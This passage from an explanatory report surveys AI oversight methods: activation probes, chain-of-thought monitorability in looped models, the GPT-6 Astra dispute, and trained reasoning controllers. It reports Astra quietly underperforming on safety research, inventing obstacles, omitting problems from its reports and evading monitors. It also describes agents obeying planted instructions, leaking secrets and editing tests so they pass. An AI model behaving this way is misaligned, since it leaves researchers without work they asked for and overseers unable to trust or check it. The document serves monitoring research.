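A probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001%. Copying the activations out of the model also takes time, but Gao found no measurable delay for single requests and a delay of only 0.067% for batches of eight.

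Each probe normally covers one kind of behaviour, so a provider may want many probes. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that the weights of ordinary probes become a burden when there are many of them. It proposes compact, human-readable logical rules instead, and stress-tests a system that runs 1,000 of them at once.

A probe can also run while the model is generating, so the scaffold could cut off a tool call before the model finishes writing it. However, very early probe results may contain little useful information. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning agents form the decision to follow a planted instruction while they reason, not when they read the instruction.

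Raghav measured how early a probe can warn that an agent will leak a secret. The target agent holds a secret, such as a deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for it for up to 20 rounds, and the target often refuses several times before giving in. The probe, on the open model Qwen3-32B, reads activations at the last input token of each model call, before the target writes its reply. In scenarios left out of training, it identified the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when Raghav retrained the probe to predict a leak one call ahead, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, for predicting whether the run would ever leak. An overseer could use the warning to block the message but would not get it much earlier.

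Some failures seem easier to predict. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes to stop agent runs that are likely to fail, for example because the agent has misunderstood the task. It found that the probes gave a stronger early signal than monitoring behaviour alone.

### Comparisons with language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other datasets. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth of the computation of language models with similar accuracy. As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its results. The models are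 old now, and detecting high-stakes conversations isn't the same as detecting misbehaviour.

Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a more demanding test. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares a simple probe that averages its token scores, the probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor:

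| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

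The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, probably because a short harmful request has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. One probe that used the highest scores instead missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest result. Training another design directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

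One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its overall error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, and the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe outperforms all the language models, but their results table doesn't support that. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%. When it passed the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but they screen what users ask for, which is a different task from judging what an agent does.

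*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety research group FAR.AI, tested probes on agents. The researchers trained the probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, using 163,016 labelled transcripts. Most of the transcripts end with a yes-or-no question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest answer. To monitor an agent, the researchers insert a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores. If the coding agent has just rewritten the payment test and the probe's score for lying is much higher for "No" than for "Yes", the monitor flags the step.

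In the tests, every agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a large open model used as a monitor. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset, and worked much better on large models than on the smallest ones.

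These results probably overstate the advantage of probes. The language-model monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI found very useful. They also didn't receive the system prompt, so the agent's activations could reflect secret instructions that the monitors lacked. The researchers set the 1% thresholds on the test data itself, and on the second set of tasks they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid too many false alarms. The method also needs some extra computation for the question, and it can't warn of a problem until the agent has written the tool call.

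Raghav's experiment suggests another reason for caution. On new runs, the probe caught 82% of leaking calls while flagging 5.5% of the calls in runs where the target never gave in. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a transcript, caught 26% at a similar false positive rate. But Jev had not been trained on these leaks, and a word-counting classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.98 for the probe. Most of the probe's advantage over Jev therefore came from the labelled examples rather than from access to activations.

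Even this accurate probe would be poorly suited to stopping runs automatically. Only 24% of its flags marked real leaks, and it raised at least one flag in 59% of the runs where the target kept the secret. A threshold strict enough to limit interruptions to about one in twenty of those runs caught only 26% of the leaking runs.

### What a probe has learned to detect

A probe can separate the training examples perfectly and still detect the wrong thing. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish AgentDojo runs in which the agent followed a planted instruction from all other runs. The probe raised an alarm before the unsafe action in all 141 runs where the agent followed the instruction, but it also raised one in all 99 runs where the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it. An overseer would want to know whether the agent was going to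 obey the planted text, but the probe had mostly learned to detect the text itself.

Sinha then retrained probes using only runs that contained a planted instruction, so that the instruction's presence no longer helped them predict the unsafe action. The best probe predicted that action with an AUROC of 0.853. A word-based classifier trained on the same runs scored 0.855, so here too the choice of training examples mattered more than access to activations.

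Raghav's probe is similarly poor at separating permitted sharing from forbidden sharing. When the target shared the secret immediately after reading it, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of cases, whether the operator had forbidden sharing or allowed it. By contrast, *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports a readout, taken before the agent writes its tool call, that separates unauthorised actions from the same actions when authorised. A probe probably needs both authorised and unauthorised examples in its training data to learn this distinction. The shop should therefore include runs in which the developer asked for a test to be changed, or its probe may fire on every edit to a test.

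A team that uses a model through an API usually can't read its activations, but it can ask whether the provider runs probes, or train an ordinary text classifier on its own labelled tool calls. If a team runs its own model, it has to recheck the probe whenever it changes the model, because the same activation values may no longer mean the same thing.

### Detecting unfamiliar misbehaviour

There is some evidence that probes can generalise to problems they weren't trained on. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on a model's middle layers could detect types of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data. The errors were mistakes, however, not attempts by the model to do something forbidden.

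Sinha's probes had mixed success when the attacks changed. The one that scored 0.853 on familiar attacks scored only 0.572 on attacks with different wording and 0.684 on travel tasks. A cruder probe, which only measures whether an activation vector is closer to the average bad example or the average good one, scored 0.763 on familiar attacks, 0.756 on the reworded ones, and 0.837 on travel tasks. There were only 15 unsafe travel runs, so the 0.837 is very uncertain. Still, developers who pick the probe with the best score on familiar data could easily pick one that works badly on new data.

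Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. They used eight versions of an open model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it, so the same denial could be false from one version and true from another. The probes separated true from false denials with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. But a much simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe.

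Gao proves that activations can't contain any information beyond the model's full input, because the model computes them from that input. The hidden-goal result is consistent with this because the goal came from training and is stored in the model's parameters, and a monitor that reads only the transcript has no access to those parameters.

The version with the score of 0.63 may not have been lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for such tests may not believe their statements are false. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this was true of that version, and their probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the model's input included an example of its hidden behaviour.

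Another version steered customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only if the system prompt described them as enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers. When the system prompt described the customer as a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. A developer who tested the model only with free-user prompts could conclude that it had no hidden goal.

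A lie detector also can't catch an agent that is sincerely wrong about what it may do. If the coding agent takes "make the payment test pass" as permission to change the expected total, it may believe it did nothing the developer hadn't asked for, in which case "no" would be an honest answer. To catch that edit, the shop would need a probe trained on edited tests or a rule that checks the file path.

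## Monitoring models that reason with less written text

CoT monitoring works best when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, and newer models have to write out less of it, partly because they are more capable. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can get only so far in one step of computation, so to solve a harder problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads that back as input for the next step. A model that gets further in each step needs to write down fewer intermediate results. On the payment test, an older model might write a page of arithmetic before discovering that the code rounds each item instead of the total. A stronger model might see this as soon as it reads the function and write only the fix.

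Another possible reason is that stronger models make fewer mistakes while reasoning and so write less text correcting them (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). Developers can also change a model's architecture so that it does more computation before each word.

### Counting layer passes

An ordinary language model processes each token through a stack of layers once, from first to last. Information from earlier tokens can enter at each layer, but it only moves to later layers. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token.

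Continuous-thought models don't have this restriction. Instead of choosing a word, such a model feeds the vector from its last layer straight back in as the next input, and it can do this many times before it returns to words. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, sends information through some or all of its layers more than once before it writes each token. If T is the number of loops, the number of layer passes per token is

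L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_loop is the number of layers in the loop and L_fixed is the number outside it. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open looped model, has 48 layers, all in the loop, and normally runs them four times, which makes 0 + 4 × 48 = 192 passes. Here is the same 48-layer stack in different designs:

| Design | Layer passes before the next readable token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 |
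| Looped 4 times | 192 |
| Looped 8 times | 384 |
| Continuous thought, with 10 vectors before the next word | 11 × 48 = 528 |

Over 192 passes, an ordinary model would write four tokens, while the looped model writes one. The number of loops limits how many passes a looped model makes before it writes a token, but a continuous-thought model's passes keep adding up until it writes one.

More passes don't necessarily mean proportionally more reasoning, because the model reuses the same layers. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run. These savings give developers a reason to use loops even if they would prefer readable reasoning.

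Most of the intervention points from earlier sections survive these changes:

| Point in the run | Ordinary model | Looped model | Continuous-thought model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model starts | Restrict tools and folders | Same | Same |
| During the reasoning | Read the text and stop after any token | Same, but more happens between tokens | Nothing to read until the model returns to words |
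| Inside the computation | Probe the layers | Probe the layers on each loop | Probe the layers or the vectors the model feeds back |
| At a tool call, its result or the final message | Check, block or alter it | Same | Same |

An operator could in principle stop a looped model between loops, but would have only activations to base that decision on. A probe trained on the first loop may also fail on the fourth, because the same layer receives different input in each loop.

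The shop's rule about asking the developer before any edit to a test file would work with all three designs, since it checks the tool call. But the shop could lose the reasoning text that shows why the agent wants to make the edit.

### What happened when researchers added loops

Wang and colleagues tested whether more loops make a model's CoT less useful to a monitor. They used Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, because Ouro was the only open family they knew of that reasons well and lets the user change the number of loops. They ran each model with 4, 6 and 8 loops and changed nothing else about it.

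The 865 questions came from eight tasks. In five of them (logic, health, safety, engineering and science), the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (knowledge, preference and law), it included a condition that should affect the answer. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the model's text acknowledged using this information. The researchers also repeated the tests after telling the model to keep the information out of its reasoning.

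The score is the monitor's recall, corrected for how often the model would have succeeded without the added information. Under a direct instruction to conceal the cue, the scores of the smaller model fell on three tasks:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores for health and safety showed no consistent decline, and those for knowledge, preference and law hardly changed. These results are for a monitor that read only the CoT. A monitor that read all the model's messages showed the same pattern, so the final answers didn't make up for what was missing from the reasoning. For a third monitor, which the paper calls "action-only", scores dropped significantly on the knowledge, preference and law tasks. This drop is hard to interpret because the paper's definition of that monitor includes the CoT,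 which contradicts its name.

Changes in accuracy and response length don't explain this result well. The models were about as accurate with 8 loops as with 4, and they didn't write less. The smaller model's average response grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens under the instruction to conceal. However, the models used the user's guess differently. In one logic puzzle, the reasoning contained 22 marked references to the guess with 4 loops, and the model openly worked towards it. With 6 loops there were 6 references, and the model treated the guess as a check on its own work. With 8 loops there were none, although the final answer was the same.

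However, the decline appeared when the researchers told the model to hide the cue. A model with more loops may be better at following that instruction, which would be a different problem from reasoning that no longer needs text. The researchers also ran each question only four times per condition, so some questions that seemed to depend on the cue probably didn't. The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%.

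Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer passes. Without any instruction to conceal, it scored 81.35% on average, while the ordinary models scored between 67.18% and 76.92%. Under the direct instruction it scored 78.75%, and only one of the six did better. The models differ in their training data and much else, so this doesn't show that loops help, but it is some evidence that a twofold loop needn't make a small model much harder to monitor. However, Nick Kuhn and others, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

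### OpenAI's two proxies

Architecture is only one influence on monitorability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (published 10 November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues also examined pretraining, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated data at OpenAI. They used two proxies for monitorability rather than measuring it directly.

**No-CoT capability** is how well a model does a task when it has to answer without writing any reasoning. A model that can do the whole task this way can complete it without producing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

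**CoT controllability** is how well a model can follow instructions about what appears in its reasoning while it solves a real task. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures controllability because deliberate evasion is hard to test. A model may have no reason to evade a monitor during a test, and if it doesn't evade one, it may be either unable to or honest.

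The study linked each part of development to one of the proxies:

| Part of development | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | No-CoT capability rises as perplexity falls |
| Architecture | Some changes raise no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can raise CoT controllability |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Developers spend heavily to lower it because nearly everything else a model can do improves along with it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI put the logarithm of perplexity on its main evaluation set at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced important results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. If the study is right,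 a model at that level should also be able to do more without writing anything down.

The best public figures on the size of the change are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its CoT controllability is 60.9%, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast, a news site that attributes the figures to OpenAI's system card. Understanding AI quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a CoT were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable completed 20% of such tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would complete about 68% (odds of 2.15).

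The increase in controllability is a sharp change from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their CoTs even when told they were being monitored, and that their control decreased with longer reasoning and additional training. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so developers shouldn't count on more training to keep it low.

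Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of their tests, models with more control over their CoTs were no better at evading monitors. A model that can work without a CoT may still write an informative one, just as someone who can do a sum mentally may still write it out. The study nevertheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as they become more intelligent.

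Training can also make CoTs more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports further results from rewarding reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. This improved monitorability in models whose CoTs had become less monitorable in any of three ways, including through training to compress the reasoning and training against a monitor. However, it doesn't remove the model's ability to work without the text, so it probably helps more with careless omissions than with a model that has a reason to hide something.

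### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its CoT than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, even to a monitor with the full context, so the drop isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

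OpenAI also gives reasons not to overreact. It found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had asked the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

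The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because a monitor raises fewer flags when a model behaves better but also when less is visible to the monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI bases key evidence of Astra's good behaviour on monitoring its CoT, though the same card describes that monitoring as less reliable than before. A drop in flags would be more convincing if people had also checked what the agent did to files and servers in a sample of unflagged runs.

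Much of the public argument was about architecture. Just before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, said that if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Understanding AI identifies the design as recurrent depth, but Wang and colleagues treat Astra's use of loops as speculation.

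Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that Astra thinks at great length between words. A continuous-thought model could reach much more than double the depth, and Nanbeige, which uses two loops, was no less monitorable than comparable models. But the reply only addresses how many layers the information passes through, and the system card reported a drop in how much a monitor can learn from the text, whatever the cause. Critics also worry that later models will use many more loops now that a few have worked.

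The strongest demand came from Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. They wrote in an open letter that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. The researchers believe their advocacy on this subject contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI disputes this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

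The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Korbak, Balesni and Pachocki all co-wrote the 2025 position paper on CoT monitorability, which asked developers to evaluate and report it. Constantin (2026) points out Pachocki's role in that paper in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Korbak also co-wrote OpenAI's November study while he was at the company. In another November post, Pachocki proposed common limits that AI companies would agree not to cross until monitoring had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitors. The two sides mainly disagree about who has to stop and when. The letter asks each company to stop reducing monitorability now, while Pachocki's limits would depend on agreement between competitors. An agreement would remove the fear of falling behind a less careful rival, but until one exists, his proposal doesn't prevent OpenAI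 from releasing models that are harder to monitor.

OpenAI has since released one, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, published in November and quoted by Mowshowitz, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. It is also more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work, which makes its closing messages less reliable. Monitors that read both the CoT and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

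Reading the CoT can even make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the same card, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also received the full CoT. The card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the worse result. The monitor may have accepted GPT-6 Astra's justifications. The Institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process full CoTs only with OpenAI's own models, which the Institute says made its evaluations less effective.

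### Underperformance without a stated decision

While using Astra for their own work, OpenAI's researchers also found that on safety and alignment tasks it sometimes added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the CoT contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report on the problem at length.

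To test whether the subject of the work made a difference, OpenAI built matched coding tasks. One version presented the task as safety research and the other as work on model capabilities. A hidden rubric listed things that a good solution should include, and graders counted how many Astra completed:

| | Capabilities framing | Safety-research framing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric items that GPT-6 Astra completed | About 16% | About 10% |

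The gap of 6 percentage points amounts to roughly 40% fewer completed items. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the same comparison.

OpenAI then removed the runs in which Astra openly refused or wrote that it had decided to withhold help, but most of the gap remained. It shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every run in which the CoT expressed even brief ethical doubt. A monitor that checks for a plan to underperform would therefore miss most of these cases, though checking for ethical doubt would provide some useful information. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

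Expressions of ethical doubt would make a poor alarm by themselves. In employees' ordinary use of Codex, Astra expressed such doubt in 7.9% of CoTs on safety-related tasks. It wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of requests for safety and alignment work, compared with 0.11% for capabilities work. If all of those safety cases also contained doubt, they would make up only about 3% of the CoTs flagged for doubt. OpenAI thinks the 0.25% figure may understate how often Astra underperforms on safety work, since its experiment found underperformance without any such statement. A sensible response to doubt would be to check the finished work more closely rather than halt the task.

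Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, said there was no evidence that the model was following a strategy to undermine safety research. He suggested a simpler explanation, that the model judges the tasks questionable but avoids refusing outright. Much safety research involves work that looks harmful out of context, such as training a model to evade monitors. When Astra did give a reason, it wrote that it was being safe. The effect of the instruction to be careful also fits this explanation better than it fits a deliberate attempt to slow the research down.

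Whatever the motive, though, the result is the same for the person who asked for the work. If Astra had refused, the researchers would have known to use another model. Instead, one project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the team replaced Astra.

A tendency to put less effort into uncomfortable tasks could easily be the kind of unwritten influence that Bürger and colleagues found in ordinary models, so it need not involve loops. OpenAI found the tendency by comparing results on matched tasks. If the shop suspected that its agent worked less carefully on payment code than on the rest of the site, it could similarly give the agent the same bug to fix in both places and compare how many hidden tests the repairs pass.

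### Deciding how much to rely on the text

A team that uses CoT monitoring can start by measuring how well its agent works without a CoT. General benchmarks are of limited use here, because a model may need written reasoning for one task and not for another. The shop would set up a copy of its system with a fake payment account and run each task twice, once normally and once with reasoning switched off. The list should include the things the shop wants to prevent as well as the agent's ordinary work. The results might look like this:

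| Task | Success with a CoT | Success without a CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the rounding bug | 92% | 70% |
| Rewrite the test so that it passes | 100% | 98% |
| Find the payment key, work out which account it opens and send a payment | 64% | 0% |

Given these results, a CoT monitor would be a reasonable safeguard against misuse of the key but a poor one against test editing, which the agent can do without written reasoning.

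A score of zero without a CoT can be misleading. If the agent fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Some providers don't let customers switch reasoning off, so the shop might have to use the lowest setting and accept some hidden reasoning. The model might also do badly on purpose, which Astra has done undetected when asked to. A high score without a CoT is therefore stronger evidence that monitoring will fail than a low score is that monitoring will work.

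The test should cover whole runs, because an agent can also record intermediate work outside its CoT. Each tool call and result becomes part of its input, so an agent with no CoT can still work through a long job in many small steps. This helps the overseer in one respect, since all those steps are in the trajectory and a gate can check them. An agent's ability to reason without writing matters less when it has to do more of its work through tools.

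If the model succeeds too often without a chain of thought, the shop may be able to choose a different model. OpenAI found that a smaller model with more reasoning effort can match a larger one with little effort, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model also uses more computation, so the shop would have to decide whether the readable reasoning is worth it. The extra computation seems easier to justify for an agent that handles payments than for one that updates documentation.

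These measurements apply only to the model version tested. GPT-6.2 Astra came about two months after GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors in some tests. The shop should repeat its own tasks on every new version before adopting it, and again whenever it changes the reasoning-effort setting. If its provider gives it access to the full reasoning, it can also run the evaluations that Guan and colleagues released.

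When an agent performs well without a CoT, monitoring has to rely more on checks of its actions, and on activation probes if the model's operator can provide them. OpenAI similarly says the Astra results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the CoT.

The CoT is still worth reading in these cases, as long as the monitor that reads it can only add flags. In the UK test, adding such a monitor to the actions-only monitor would have kept the share of violations caught at 81% or higher, but people would have had more false alarms to review.

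## Monitoring controllers that are themselves trained

When a controller is ordinary code, an engineer can read the rule to find out why it made a decision. If a trained model makes the decisions instead, they may still pass through an interface where engineers can log and overrule them, but the reasons for them are in learned weights. In the earlier notation, the choice is still c = k(u), but k is now a neural network.

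Suppose the shop's log records that the controller received a proposed edit to the payment test and chose to continue without asking the developer. If k is a rule, an engineer can work out which condition failed, but if k is a trained network, the log shows little beyond its input and choice. A trained controller can therefore pass the test of separation and still be hard to supervise.

### A second model that steers the reasoner

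Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, use a small language model to steer the reasoning of another. The reasoner's weights stay fixed and only the controller learns. Their system, ACTS, works in a loop:

1. The controller receives the question, the reasoning so far and the percentage of the token budget that remains.
2. It picks one of seven strategies (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarize or conclude) and writes a short opening phrase, such as "Wait, let me verify".
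3. Software adds the phrase to the end of the reasoning text, and the reasoner continues from there to the end of a paragraph.
4. The loop repeats until the controller picks "conclude" or the reasoner stops by itself.

The controller first learns by imitation. Xia and colleagues took written solutions to maths problems, had a language model label the strategy behind each paragraph, and trained the controller to reproduce the labels and opening phrases. Reinforcement learning follows. If b is the share of the budget left at the end, negative when the run overspends, the reward is

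R = 1 + 0.5 × min(b, 0) for a correct answer

R = −0.5 × |b| for a wrong answer

A correct answer that exceeds the budget by 40% earns a reward of 0.8. A wrong answer earns −0.3 if the controller stops with 60% of the budget left, but 0 if it uses the budget exactly. This difference discourages it from giving up early on hard questions.

Qwen3-8B used 20% to 37% fewer tokens with ACTS than when reasoning alone, and scored 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points lower. The score of a weaker 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner rose from 51.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard maths problems, but fell from 92.6% to 85.2% on the easier MATH-500.

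The controller in Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, has a much smaller vocabulary. After each paragraph it chooses to continue, think fast, skip ahead or stop. "Continue" changes nothing, and each of the others appends a fixed prompt that tells the reasoner to be more concise or to finish. This controller has no example decisions to imitate. It makes several attempts at the same problem, and every correct attempt earns a base reward plus a bonus proportional to

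e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

where L is the attempt's length and the maximum and minimum cover only the correct attempts. If three correct attempts took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, e is 1, 0.5 and 0. All wrong attempts get the same penalty, so the controller gains nothing by being wrong quickly.

Wen and colleagues report that this raised the same DeepSeek reasoner's average accuracy by 4.7 points and shortened its output by 53.3%. The controller also worked on Qwen3-14B without further training. In their comparison on four benchmarks, MetaCtrl averaged 59.0% and ACTS 52.3%, but the token budget may explain part of that gap. ACTS scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 in that comparison, using 5,909 tokens per problem. Xia and colleagues measured 42.7% for ACTS at a similar length and 60.0% at about 8,200 tokens.

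With either controller, the scaffold can record each input and choice, change the choice before the reasoner continues, or swap in a different controller, because the reasoner only receives text. MetaCtrl is easier to audit because it has only four possible actions, whereas ACTS writes free text that can include part of the solution. In one ACTS training example, the opening phrase is just "A/B", the ratio that the reasoner has to calculate next.

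In ACTS, the reasoner never receives the controller's strategy labels. Apart from "conclude", which ends the reasoning, a label affects the reasoner only through the phrase that comes with it. If the logged label is "check" but the phrase leads the reasoner to try something new, the label is misleading. Even an accurate label doesn't explain why the controller chose to check at that point.

Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is readable or the method acceptable. Suppose the shop trained a controller like this on coding tasks and counted a passing test as a correct answer. The controller could learn to write "Alternatively, maybe the expected total is wrong", because this often leads the reasoner to edit the test so that it passes, which is rewarded. A CoT monitor would treat the whole passage as the reasoner's own thinking, so the scaffold should record which model wrote which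 words. Halving the reasoning could also remove the sentence that a monitor needs.

### Small heads on the model's own activations

Ghasemabadi and colleagues don't use a second language model for the decision. They train two activation probes, called heads. The capability head estimates whether the model can handle the case. The resolution head gives three scores, for asking for more information, calling a tool, and declaring that the task isn't possible with the means available. A written rule then makes the choice:

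1. If the capability score is below 0.8, hand the case to a stronger model.
2. Otherwise, if the highest of the three resolution scores is above 0.5, take the action it stands for.
3. Otherwise, proceed directly.

With invented scores for the shop's coding agent, the rule gives these decisions:

| Situation | Capability | Ask | Use a tool | Not possible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug involves three unfamiliar services | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Hand to the stronger model |
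| The test and the specification disagree | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Ask the developer |
| The rounding bug is plain from the code | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.05 | Proceed |

The first situation has the highest score for asking, but the rule never uses that score because it checks capability first. The stronger model takes over and may or may not ask. If the shop would rather consult the developer in such cases, an engineer can reverse the order of the checks. The heads are less transparent than this rule because, as with any probe, a score of 0.62 may reflect only a style of writing that often preceded questions in the training data.

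Another language model produced the training labels for the capability head by scoring the main model's answers against reference answers. The head therefore predicts that model's scores, including the mistaken ones. The resolution head was trained on When2Call, a dataset that gives the correct response to each request, so its predictions can differ from what the main model did.

The heads improved decisions substantially but left many wrong. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on When2Call rose from 57.9% to 69.5%. On AndroidWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 32-billion-parameter one succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 47% for the small model alone and 58% for the large one alone. The combined system called the large model 300 times, compared with 3,595 times when the large model worked alone.

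In a web-search test, the capability head increased Qwen3-VL-4B's searches from 67 to 518 and reduced the necessary searches it missed from 708 to 244. A better controller can therefore send many more calls to a gate in front of the tools. Prompting the small model to hand over when unsure worked badly because it rarely did so.

The heads normally read activations from the complete output, so the scaffold has to hold a proposed tool call until the scores arrive. Ghasemabadi and colleagues also trained a version of the capability head on the first 200 tokens, which gives an earlier but less accurate warning.

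### Controllers in code and a model trained to use them

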